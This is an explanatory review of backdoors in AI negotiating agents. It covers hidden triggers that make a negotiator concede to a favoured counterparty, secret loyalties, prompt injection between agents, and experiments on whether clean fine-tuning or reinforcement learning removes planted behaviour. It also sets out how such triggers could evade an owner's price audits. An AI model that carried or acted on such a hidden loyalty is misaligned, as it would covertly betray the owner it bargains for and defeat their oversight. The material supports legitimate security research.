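# AI negotiators with hidden concession triggers, and whether training or testing can remove them

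## AI negotiators, backdoors and the stages of training

An AI negotiator is a software agent, built on a large language model, that bargains over price or other terms for a person or organisation, called its owner. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way when a particular input appears and leaves its other behaviour normal. A negotiator with a backdoor would bargain normally with everyone except a counterparty who supplies a secret phrase or has a certain identity. That counterparty would get terms that nobody else could get. The rule would come from a supplier, meaning whoever provided the model or the data or training that shaped it.

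### What an AI negotiator does

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained with each other to buy and sell real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and no human approved any sale. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

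In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a prompt with a product's features and retail price. The buyer's agent also got a budget, and the seller's agent got the wholesale cost. Each prompt set a goal, a limit that the agent must not cross and some rules of conduct, such as keeping the budget private. The buyer's agent opened with an offer, and the two exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds until the buyer's side accepted or walked away.

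The limit in such a brief works as a reservation price, the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *reservation price* explains that this limit depends on the party's best alternative, since a deal worse than that is not worth taking. Suppose a buyer can get boxes elsewhere for $10 each, and a seller can sell them elsewhere for $8. Any price between $8 and $10 leaves both better off, so those prices are the range of possible agreement. If the seller could get $11 elsewhere, there would be no deal unless one of them changed their limit.

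A concession is something a party gives up while bargaining, usually a change in price but sometimes a promise. It can be expensive without crossing the reservation price. If the seller's agent lowers its price from $9.50 to $8.05 a box on an order of 100,000 boxes, its owner loses $145,000, even though the price is still within the limit in the brief. Owners may not notice the loss. Anthropic secretly ran versions of its market in which some employees had a weaker model. Those employees got measurably worse prices but rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs.

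A competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025 showed how much an agent's manner can vary. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran a round robin of more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. The final scenarios were the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, the impression it left on its counterpart and the number of turns it took.

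Agents with warm, friendly prompts did better overall than colder agents, mainly because they reached more deals, though they earned slightly less per deal. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they closed but ended in deadlock more often. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so these differences came from the prompts. An owner can read a prompt, but it is much harder to inspect what training has put into the underlying model.

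### How a model is trained, and by whom

A language model computes its replies using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in stages, and different organisations may carry out different stages.

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The model processes a huge body of text, much of it from the web, while an algorithm adjusts its weights to make it slightly better at predicting each next word. This produces a base model, which has a broad knowledge of language and facts but no consistent way of behaving. Few organisations can afford this stage, so most owners rent a finished model from its maker or download one whose weights the maker has published.

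Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For a negotiator, each example would pair the conversation so far with a skilled negotiator's next reply. A company can write these examples itself or buy them from a data seller. It can also train a cheaper model on logs from a stronger "teacher" model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as increasingly common for AI agents.

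In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Nobody supplies the right answer. The method suits bargaining because profit is easy to compute. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports results for a seller's agent built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reinforcement learning raised the share of the agent's negotiations that ended in a deal from 35.5% to 82.8%, and cut sales below cost from 14.8% to zero.

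In adversarial training, human or automated testers look for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and developers then train it to behave well on them. Developers use this method mostly to make models safer. How much misbehavior it removes depends on which inputs the testers find.

| Stage | Who may run it | Who else can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Maker of the base model | Anyone whose text enters the training data |
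| Supervised fine-tuning | Maker of the base model, a fine-tuning contractor or the owner | Data sellers; whoever runs the teacher model or the websites it visits |
| Reinforcement learning | Maker of the base model, a fine-tuning contractor or the owner | Whoever writes the scoring rule or provides the simulated counterparties |
| Adversarial training | Maker of the base model, a fine-tuning contractor or the owner | Whoever decides which inputs the testers try |

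An owner with its own engineers may control everything after pretraining, while one that rents a finished negotiator controls only the prompt.

### Backdoors and triggers

The trigger is the input that activates a backdoor, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a counterparty. Boisvert and colleagues put the definition as a formula. Let *o* be what the agent observes at a given moment, for instance the messages so far, and let *t* be the trigger. A policy, π, is the model's rule for turning an observation into an action. A backdoored model then follows

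π(*o*) = π†(*o*) if *t* appears in *o*, and π\*(*o*) otherwise,

where π\* is the normal policy and π† the malicious one. In a negotiator, π\* would be competent bargaining and π† might be a run of concessions.

The formula describes a perfect switch, which a model that has learned its rule from examples will only approximate. Two rates measure how closely. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it shows that behaviour anyway. If a negotiator gives in during 170 of 200 sessions that contain the secret phrase, and during 3 of 1,000 that do not, its attack success rate is 85% and its false trigger rate is 0.3%. Whoever planted the rule wants a high attack success rate and a false trigger rate close to zero, because every false trigger is an unexplained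 concession that the owner might investigate.

Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when its success rate is high and the agent still completes its ordinary tasks. Task completion is a weak test of whether a negotiator is behaving normally, because an agent that accepts the worst terms its principal would allow has still closed a deal. Measuring false triggers in bargaining therefore requires comparing the agent's terms with those an untampered model gets.

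That comparison can be noisy, because untampered models also make bad deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the mid-range models and none for the strongest. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a buyer's agent with a budget of $500 agreed to pay $900 for a phone. An occasional planted concession would be hard to distinguish from errors like these. A loss-making contract from one of the strongest models would stand out far more, though a poor price that didn't cause a loss still might not.

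### Prompt injections and jailbreaks

Some attacks on AI negotiators need no backdoor. One of the MIT agents, Inject+Voss, used a message that looked like a system instruction to ask its counterparts to list their offers, from opening to best and final. It assured them that the sender would not see the answers. Counterparts that complied gave away their private positions. The agent was among the best in the competition at claiming value but in the bottom 4% for the impression it left.

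This was a prompt injection, which is outside text disguised as an instruction that diverts the model from its owner's task. Nobody had tampered with the counterparts' training. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that developers design language models to follow instructions, and an agent may follow a stranger's instructions too unless its makers have built it to resist them.

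A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model breaks rules it would otherwise keep, for example by revealing information it should withhold. Like a prompt injection, it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. People use the two terms loosely and they overlap. Roughly, a jailbreak gets past the model's own restrictions, while an injection inserts a command that is made to look as if it has someone else's authority.

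An injection or a jailbreak exploits a weakness that ordinary training left behind, so it should work about as well on a clean copy of the model that no attacker has touched. A backdoor's trigger should have no special effect on that copy, because only the backdoored model has learned the hidden rule. Making a negotiator resistant to injections does not by itself deal with backdoors, since a trigger need not resemble an instruction.

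The categories can still overlap. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an injection can become a backdoor if it works on a teacher model that is producing training examples. The student model trained on those examples learns the injected behaviour and shows it later when similar text appears.

### From image classifiers to agents

Research on backdoors in neural networks grew quickly after *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper considers a customer who cannot afford to train an image classifier, and so either pays a cloud company to do it or downloads a trained network and adapts it. The customer accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on test images kept back for this check. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of American street signs that would pass, losing less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, but that read a stop sign as a speed limit when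 the sign carried a small sticker. Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible back door to hack AI's decisions* reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and that the most effective of the three triggers, a sticker of a bomb, succeeded 94.2% of the time.

The check failed because the test images did not contain the trigger, and tests of a negotiator can fail for the same reason. Gu and colleagues also distinguished their attack from adversarial examples, which are slight alterations to an image that make an honestly trained network misclassify it. They regarded adversarial examples as bugs, but expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because the purpose of a neural network is to recognise particular properties of an input and treat them specially.

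Language models gave attackers more places to interfere. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) traces the research that followed BadNets. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could feasibly poison datasets gathered from the web by altering a tiny fraction of them. Wan and colleagues then found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, was especially vulnerable. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in their "sleeper agent" experiments that planted behaviour survived training meant to make the model safe. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that backdoors in downloadable models survive standard functional testing, much as the one in the street-sign classifier did.

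When a model acts as an agent, the planted behaviour can be an action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists planning, using software tools and executing commands among the things a backdoor may affect. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on agents that handled retail and airline customers or carried out tasks on websites. A few poisoned examples were enough to make an agent leak confidential user information in over 80% of cases when the trigger was present, while it continued its normal work. None of these agents negotiated, so the result applies to negotiators only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because accepting an offer, like sending data to an outside server, is one of many steps the agent has permission to take.

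An owner who bargains through a model that other people built therefore needs to know whether later training, by the owner or anyone else, removes a trigger that a supplier planted earlier. The owner also needs to know whether anyone can find the trigger by questioning the model or examining its weights.

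## How a secret phrase or identity marker could trigger a concession

How hard a trigger is to find or remove depends partly on what the trigger is and what the agent does when it appears. Suppose a company buys supplies through an AI agent with a backdoor that favours certain sellers. When one of those sellers includes the trigger in an offer, the agent bargains less hard than usual and accepts a high price that is still within its limit.

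### From the trigger to the signed deal

The trigger has to be in the text the model processes. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) distinguishes triggers in the user's request from triggers in something the agent observes while it works. A buyer's agent would observe the seller's offer, so the seller could put the trigger there without access to the buyer's systems.

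The model then builds a reply piece by piece, using its weights to calculate the probability of each continuation given the conversation so far. In a backdoored model, an odd phrase in the seller's greeting can make a generous counteroffer much more probable. No line of code contains this rule. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a user could spot such a rule in a program's structure but not in a neural network's weights.

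Training can change how an agent concedes. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports on small language models that bargained over Craigslist goods, among other things. After reinforcement learning, the buyer's agent opened with a lower offer, conceded more slowly, and was less likely to make a sudden large concession after a rejection. That training made the agent less willing to concede to anyone, whereas a backdoor would make it more willing to concede, but only to a counterparty who supplied the trigger.

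A trigger could make the agent concede at different points in the conversation, for example by making a weaker opening offer or revealing its reservation price, the limit of what it would accept. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate car sales and found that the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while how much each side cared about price predicted it only weakly. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested a simple rule-based agent that kept 70% of the gain available to it. When Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its reservation price, it kept nothing, because the scripted counterparty then offered that price and refused to move.

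The trigger may need to appear only once. A language model normally processes the whole transcript again before each reply, so a phrase in the seller's first message is still part of the input ten messages later. If the agent then accepts the seller's price and has authority to close deals, as the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal did, no person has to approve the price. A software check that the price is below the owner's limit would not catch a concession that stays within that limit.

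### Secret phrases and identity markers

A secret phrase works like a password. Somebody has to give it to the seller, and the seller has to put it in a message, so people on both sides know about the arrangement and the phrase ends up in the owner's message logs. The phrase can also leak, and a rival seller who saw it in a forwarded email could start getting the same terms. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) makes a similar point about backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which any opponent aware of the backdoor can exploit. A supplier could prevent such reuse by using a digital signature to tie each trigger to a single deal.

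An identity marker is a detail that shows who the counterparty is, such as a company name, an address or a letterhead. Because ordinary correspondence already includes such details, nobody at the favoured company has to do anything, or even know that the backdoor exists, and the logs contain nothing unusual. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, studied a similar case, in which innocent users set off a backdoor by typing an everyday expression.

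Identity markers have drawbacks for whoever plants them. An address might activate the backdoor for every other tenant of the same building, and an impostor could copy a letterhead. The main drawback is that a tester can guess a marker. If a company has 5,000 approved sellers, a tester can check every name, for instance by swapping the counterparty's name in otherwise identical negotiations. A secret phrase is much harder to guess, because four words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10 million billion possible phrases, far too many to try.

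*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that when a model favours a particular actor, the list of actors who might plausibly have arranged this is long but finite, whereas an arbitrary trigger could be almost anything. Each check takes more work, though, because someone who guesses a password sees the result at once, while testing for favouritism means separating it from the ordinary variation in a model's behaviour.

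A trigger can benefit someone other than the supplier who planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount to decide whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on data it has kept back, and the accuracy is good. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. It then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them what to change.

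The bank's tests miss this because, like the tests that missed the altered stop signs, they are very unlikely to include a triggered input. The bank bears the loss, the customer gets the loan and Snoogle collects a fee. A dishonest supplier of purchasing agents could do the same by selling a secret phrase to vendors who negotiate with those agents. Each vendor who bought the phrase would bring in more money but could also expose the scheme.

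### What the owner would see in the prices

Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to 100 for an item, and the seller would accept 60. Ordinary deals average 80, with a standard deviation of 6, and triggered deals close at 96. At 80 the two sides split the gain of 40 equally. At 96 the buyer keeps 4 and the seller gets 36. If 1 deal in 200 is triggered, the average price rises by

(96 − 80) / 200 = 0.08.

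Even without a backdoor, the average of 1,000 deals would vary by chance. Its sampling error, the typical size of that variation, is

6 / √1,000 ≈ 0.19.

The shift of 0.08 is less than half the sampling error, so the owner can't detect it from the average. For the shift to be twice the sampling error, the owner would need about 22,500 deals, and would also need to know exactly what an untampered agent pays on average.

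Looking for unusually expensive deals helps only a little. If prices follow a normal distribution, about 4 ordinary deals in 1,000 will cost 96 or more by chance. An auditor who pulled every deal in that range would find these along with the 5 triggered deals, and could not tell them apart by price alone. If one unit of price is $1,000, the triggered deals have cost the owner an extra $80,000.

Sorting the deals by seller can make a trigger easier to detect. If all five triggered deals were with the same company, that company's average would be 96. The sampling error for five deals is about 2.7, so this average is about six sampling errors above normal, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. An identity marker that favours one frequent seller could therefore show up in ordinary purchasing records, but a phrase used once by each of five sellers would not leave that pattern. A high average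 isn't proof of a backdoor, since a seller may charge more for better goods or faster delivery.

All of this assumes that the owner knows what a normal price is, but many contract terms have no market price. Suppose the buyer's agent lets the seller cut its liability cap from $5 million to $1 million. If there is a 1% chance of a loss of $5 million or more that the seller would have to cover, the change costs the buyer about $40,000 on average. If the chance is 0.1%, it costs about $4,000. It may be that nobody knows which figure is closer when the contract is signed, and the buyer might not notice the difference unless something goes wrong years later.

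Untampered agents also give such terms away. The car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied had ten terms, including price, model, interior, warranty and service package. When the two sides wanted different options on a non-price term, the buyer's agent got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers' agents that gave way on the model or interior did not get a meaningfully higher price in return, with an average difference of less than $1,000. An owner who found an unexplained concession on a warranty would have good reason to think the agent was just a poor negotiator.

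### Secret loyalties

The backdoor described so far connects one trigger to one kind of behaviour, but a secret loyalty can be much broader. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to the model's operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a government, a company or an executive at an AI developer. In a negotiation, it could be the counterparty or someone who isn't taking part.

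Secret loyalties vary in how widely they activate and how freely they act. At one extreme, the loyalty is active only after a specific password or signal. At the other, the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help the actor it favours. Its actions can likewise range from a single fixed response to whatever the model judges most useful. For a purchasing agent, the combinations might look like this:

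| When the loyalty is active | Fixed action | Action left to the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a trigger | Accepts the seller's asking price when a phrase appears | When a phrase appears, gives the seller whatever terms would help it most |
| In every negotiation | Always proposes the same shipping company | Helps the favoured company wherever it can, for example by driving its rivals away |

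The hidden concession trigger belongs in the top row. If the trigger always causes the same action, it is a conventional backdoor, and someone who finds it can see what it does in a few test negotiations. If the action is left to the model, the agent might concede on price in one deal and on payment dates in another, so an auditor who checked only prices could miss the other concessions.

The secret loyalty in the bottom row has no password to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this kind of loyalty is probably harder to instil, because the model has to learn whose interests to serve, recognise opportunities and judge when acting is too risky. It would probably take more training data than a simple link between a phrase and a response. As the model weighs whether to act, it might also leave traces that an investigator could look for, even in conversations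 where it does nothing wrong. In a model triggered by a password, those traces might appear only when the password is present.

### Triggered shopping agents and other close experiments

The closest evidence involving money comes from shopping agents. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor meant to make agents in a simulated online shop buy the most expensive item. The agents ran on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attack's average success rates were between 97% and 100%. The agents never showed the planted behaviour without any trigger, and rarely did with only part of the required sequence of triggers.

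A tampered agent could also outperform untampered ones on ordinary tasks. One, built on a model called AgentLM, completed 68% of ordinary shopping tasks, compared with 38% for the original model and 56% for a version the researchers had trained only on clean examples. An owner choosing among the three by test scores would have picked the one with the backdoor. But two of the four models had no earlier training for this shop, and after tampering they completed only 3% and 10% of ordinary tasks.

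Attacks do not always succeed that often. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model and found that attacks succeeded 3% to 80% of the time, depending only on which poisoned examples went into the training data. A low success rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to tamper with.

The shopping agents spent their users' money badly when triggered, which is close to what a backdoored buyer would do. But they did not haggle, and the first trigger was a rare string of letters in the shopper's own instruction, whereas a seller would have to put the trigger in its own messages.

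Wang, Javed and colleagues studied backdoored agents in simulated games where two jointed figures wrestled, raced to a finish line or tried to block each other's way. When its opponent briefly stood still, a backdoored agent began to play to lose, and its win rate fell by 17% to 37%. Against opponents that did not give this signal, it played about as well as a normal agent. The result shows that a competitor's behaviour can activate a backdoor, although physical games from 2021 differ greatly from contract talks.

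Xia and colleagues studied planted behaviour that lasts through a conversation. They list negotiation among the uses of "proactive" dialogue systems, which lead a user towards a goal over many exchanges, but they tested only psychological counselling and maths tutoring. In the counselling tests, the backdoor made the model steer people towards professional assessment or treatment. With the largest number of poisoned training conversations, the model did this in between 75% and 93% of its replies over 15 turns, and the false trigger rate was about 1% to 2%.

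Those percentages overstate the backdoor's effect. Xia and colleagues gave clean models the same conversation histories and found that 43% to 67% of their replies pointed the same way. The backdoor therefore added between 8 and 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the data. The difference was usually largest in the first few turns and then shrank, partly because a clean model also tends to continue with a subject that has already come up. Similarly, in a negotiation, even a clean model might be unlikely to withdraw a generous offer that a backdoored agent had already made.

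The tutoring test is closer to a concession. A student gave a wrong solution, and the planted behaviour was to agree with it. When the trigger was in the student's first message, the tutor endorsed the mistake straight away in 98.7% of cases. In a version with five open-ended turns, the success rate was 59.2%. The tutor loses nothing by giving in on a maths problem, whereas a negotiator's ordinary training would push against giving money away.

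Separate experiments have shown that agents can overspend when triggered, that an opponent can supply the trigger, that planted behaviour can continue over several turns, and that training changes how agents concede. Together, these results suggest that a bargaining agent could be made to concede on cue. None of the experiments combined these elements in a negotiation, so there is no measured success rate for such an agent.

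### The ordinary gullibility of AI negotiators

A counterparty may be able to get a very good deal without a backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, an ordinary model acting as a buyer's agent overspent its budget on a phone. In MIT's competition that year, a prompt injection fooled agents that were also ordinary models.

In a 2026 study, Liu tested 17 models with publicly available weights on tasks such as refund disputes and private sales. Depending on the model, the agent revealed its owner's reservation price in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When the counterparty's message contained a planted instruction, the agent followed it in 5% to 57% of cases. Losses in real negotiations could be smaller, because the scripted counterparty fully exploited every disclosure, which is harsher than AI counterparties usually are, and Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

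*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including stronger ones from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Twelve of the 13 closed more than 90% of the possible deals, but they captured only 52% to 69% of the available gain. All 13 did worse when the counterparty's language contained real clues about its attitude than when it did not. Warm language led them to concede too much. A friendly tone can therefore affect the price in a similar way to a secret phrase.

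The losses can be much larger when a counterparty searches for weaknesses. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had an automated opponent try different strategies against a fixed agent and keep those that earned the most. In one game, two players divided 100 units and each had costs of 30, so a deal produced a joint gain of 40. Before the search, the opponent earned 20 to 22, about half of that gain. Afterwards it earned 39 to 65, depending on the model it faced. Five of the six models gave up more than the joint gain, so on average they would have done better to walk away.

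Anyone who finds the right approach can exploit this kind of weakness, and a tester can find it without knowing a secret. It may also be fixable. Wang, Politi and colleagues turned the successful attacks into short rules for the agent's prompt, and most of those attacks then stopped working. But in Liu's test, which used only one model, neither prompting nor a software guard made much difference to how faithfully the agent served its owner.

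Gullibility also affects what a hidden trigger is worth. A seller who can talk an agent up to 96 by ordinary means has no reason to buy a secret phrase. If the agent pays everyone else about 80, the phrase is worth 16 on every deal. A trigger is also easier to notice in an agent that is harder to persuade. If a better agent still averaged 80 but its prices had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 6, practically none of its ordinary deals would reach 96, again assuming normally distributed prices, and the five triggered ones would stand out.

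## What further training on clean tasks does to a backdoor

A company that buys a model for negotiating will often fine-tune it on its own tasks before using it. If those tasks are clean, meaning that nobody has tampered with the examples, the training sometimes nearly removes a hidden rule the supplier left behind. In other experiments, attacks succeeded as often after the clean training as before it, and in one they succeeded more often. Researchers call a backdoor's survival through later training its persistence.

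Companies that build coding agents on other people's models have the same problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how tampered datasets and model files can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. Most of the evidence on whether backdoors persist in agents comes from coding, web browsing and customer service, and none of it comes from negotiation.

### Why clean examples may leave a trigger in place

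Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to give the replies in the training examples. For a single reply, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the reply's probability. A reply with 99% probability has a loss of 0.01, and one with 5% probability has a loss of about 3.

The clean-task loss is the model's average loss on the owner's examples. The backdoor loss is its average loss on inputs that contain the trigger, each paired with the planted response, so a low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the backdoor loss, but each training step may still change it.

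The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor loss, L_b, and g_c the gradient of the clean-task loss. A training step of size h changes the weights from θ to θ − h g_c, which lowers the clean-task loss. Its effect on the backdoor loss is approximately

L_b(θ − h g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − h (g_b · g_c).

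The inner product g_b · g_c is the sum, over all weights, of the two gradients' values multiplied together. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor, while a positive value means the step strengthens it.

When the trigger never occurs in the owner's data, the inner product can be close to zero. No example shows the model how to respond to the trigger, and the model behaves normally without it, so the planted rule causes no errors for training to correct. Clean training can affect the rule only indirectly, by changing weights that both ordinary replies and the planted response depend on. Training on an example that paired the trigger with a normal reply would affect the rule directly, by making the normal reply more probable on that input and leaving less probability for the planted one.

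Small effects can still add up. Suppose the planted response starts with a probability of 99%, and each of 3,000 clean steps raises the backdoor loss by 0.001. The backdoor loss rises by 3 in total, and the probability falls to about 5%. If each step raised the loss by only 0.0001, the probability would still be about 73%. The owner would see the clean-task loss fall either way and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

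Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used this approximation to study three coding models. For ordinary backdoors, they measured how far the clean gradient pointed along the backdoor gradient, which has the same sign as the inner product. The values were −0.121 for the model with 3 billion weights, −0.079 for the one with 7 billion and −0.135 for the one with 30 billion. Clean training should therefore have weakened all three backdoors, at least at first. The approximation holds only for one small step, because both gradients change as training goes on.

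### Backdoors that faded in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in each model to see what a full course of training would do to it. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent would send a file of credentials to an outside server. They then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might. They began with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successfully completed coding tasks. Then they ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for fixing a software problem and gave partial credit for coming close. The tasks for planting, fine-tuning and testing did not overlap.

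| Model size | Attack success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from one reply to each of 100 triggered inputs, so 7% and 8% differ by a single reply. A result of 7% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The fall during fine-tuning is far too large to be chance, but the changes during reinforcement learning are too small to distinguish from it. The 7-billion-parameter model had the measurement closest to zero and kept more of its backdoor than the other two, as expected from the gradient argument, though three models are too few to confirm the pattern.

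Those tests put the trigger at a random point in the agent's work. When the trigger came at the first possible point instead, the final rates were 0%, 2% and 12%, from the smallest model to the largest. A negotiator might also respond differently to a phrase in the seller's greeting than to the same phrase ten messages later, so an owner who tested only one position could get a misleading result.

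More fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, but the choice of data seemed to matter. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered the 7-billion model's rate only from 20% to 17%. When Zhan and colleagues then switched to examples the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2%. But those examples were records of failed attempts at coding tasks, and the researchers did not establish whether the agent was still as good at its job afterwards.

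In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the data used to plant the backdoor, fine-tune the models and test them overlapped. Attack success after fine-tuning was still 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one. The overlap may have made the test inputs more like the examples used to plant the backdoor, which would make the backdoor look more persistent.

None of these agents was very capable. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of 300 software problems before the tampering and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that an owner would have noticed by comparing it with the original. A supplier who prepares for the owner's training can also raise backdoor survival on the 7-billion-parameter model to about 75%, which is higher than the figures for ordinary backdoors.

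### Why reinforcement learning leaves the rest

Reinforcement learning can discourage only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, the model never produces the planted action, so that action never gets a low score. The reinforcement learning in Zhan and colleagues' experiment was also gentler than the fine-tuning before it. It used a twentieth as many steps and a step-size setting at most a hundredth as large.

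Boisvert and colleagues saw the same thing in a customer-service agent whose backdoor made it leak customers' details. They trained the agent on 200 clean retail tasks, scoring it only on whether it completed them. After three passes, its success rate at ordinary work had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Even if the training tasks had included the trigger, training with that scoring rule might not have helped remove the backdoor, because an agent could leak a customer's address, process the refund correctly and still earn full marks.

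### Backdoors that survived fine-tuning

Boisvert and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, and their backdoors survived it far better than those in the coding agents. They took customer-service agents that had learned the planted behaviour from retail tasks and trained them on up to 5,000 clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90%. Only 70 of the clean examples involved airline customers, as the test did, and the rest covered general use of software tools.

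That mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also survived when the clean data were much closer to the agent's work. After poisoning web-browsing agents, Boisvert and colleagues trained them again on the same collection of examples with every malicious one removed. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

The earlier *BadAgent* experiments (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) included a shopping agent that would buy a particular product whenever that product appeared on a site, and an operating-system agent that would download and run a malicious program. The researchers fine-tuned both kinds of agent on clean examples of the same tasks, none of which had been used to plant the backdoors. Attacks still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time across three language models with 6 to 13 billion weights.

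Wang, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Many companies fine-tune this way because it is cheap. The researchers tried adding weights to the same layers the attack had used and to different ones, since a real owner wouldn't know which to choose, and found that the choice made little difference.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

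A backdoor can also enter before any of these stages. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of it. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning, all with clean data.

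After all this training, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered requests. On any single try, the attack succeeded 50.9% of the time. Without the trigger, poisoned agents gave the command in at most 0.06% of replies, and agents from unpoisoned models never gave it.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more active. The 4-billion-parameter model's average attack success, measured over 32 tries, rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The pretraining figure varied widely across three training runs. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. Once fine-tuning had taught it to work as an agent, it could act on the planted rule. An owner who tested a base model and found little could therefore make it more dangerous by fine-tuning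 it.

The type of trigger made a large difference. The 92.7% figure is for file paths that included the company name Anthropic. A string of rare characters reached only 10.5% over 32 tries and 1.8% on a single try. The name worked just as well in file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had apparently learned to respond to the name in general. Boisvert and colleagues also found that random strings were harder for a model to learn as triggers than ordinary-looking text.

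This suggests that an identity marker, though easier for a tester to guess, might survive clean training better than a meaningless secret phrase. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the company name appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks. Part of the gap may come from how well the planted action suited the request, which would not vary in a negotiation because a concession always suits the task.

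### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in many ways at once, and the main differences are easier to see side by side.

| Experiment | Stage of planting | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, coding | Fine-tuning | New coding tasks, then reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Fine-tuning | Mostly general tool use | Above 90% |
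| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Fine-tuning | The original data without the poisoned examples | 100% |
| Wang, Xue and colleagues, shopping and operating systems | Fine-tuning | New examples of the same tasks, lightweight method | 90% to 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion model, company name | Pretraining | Three stages, from general instructions to computer tasks | 51% on one try, 93% over 32 |

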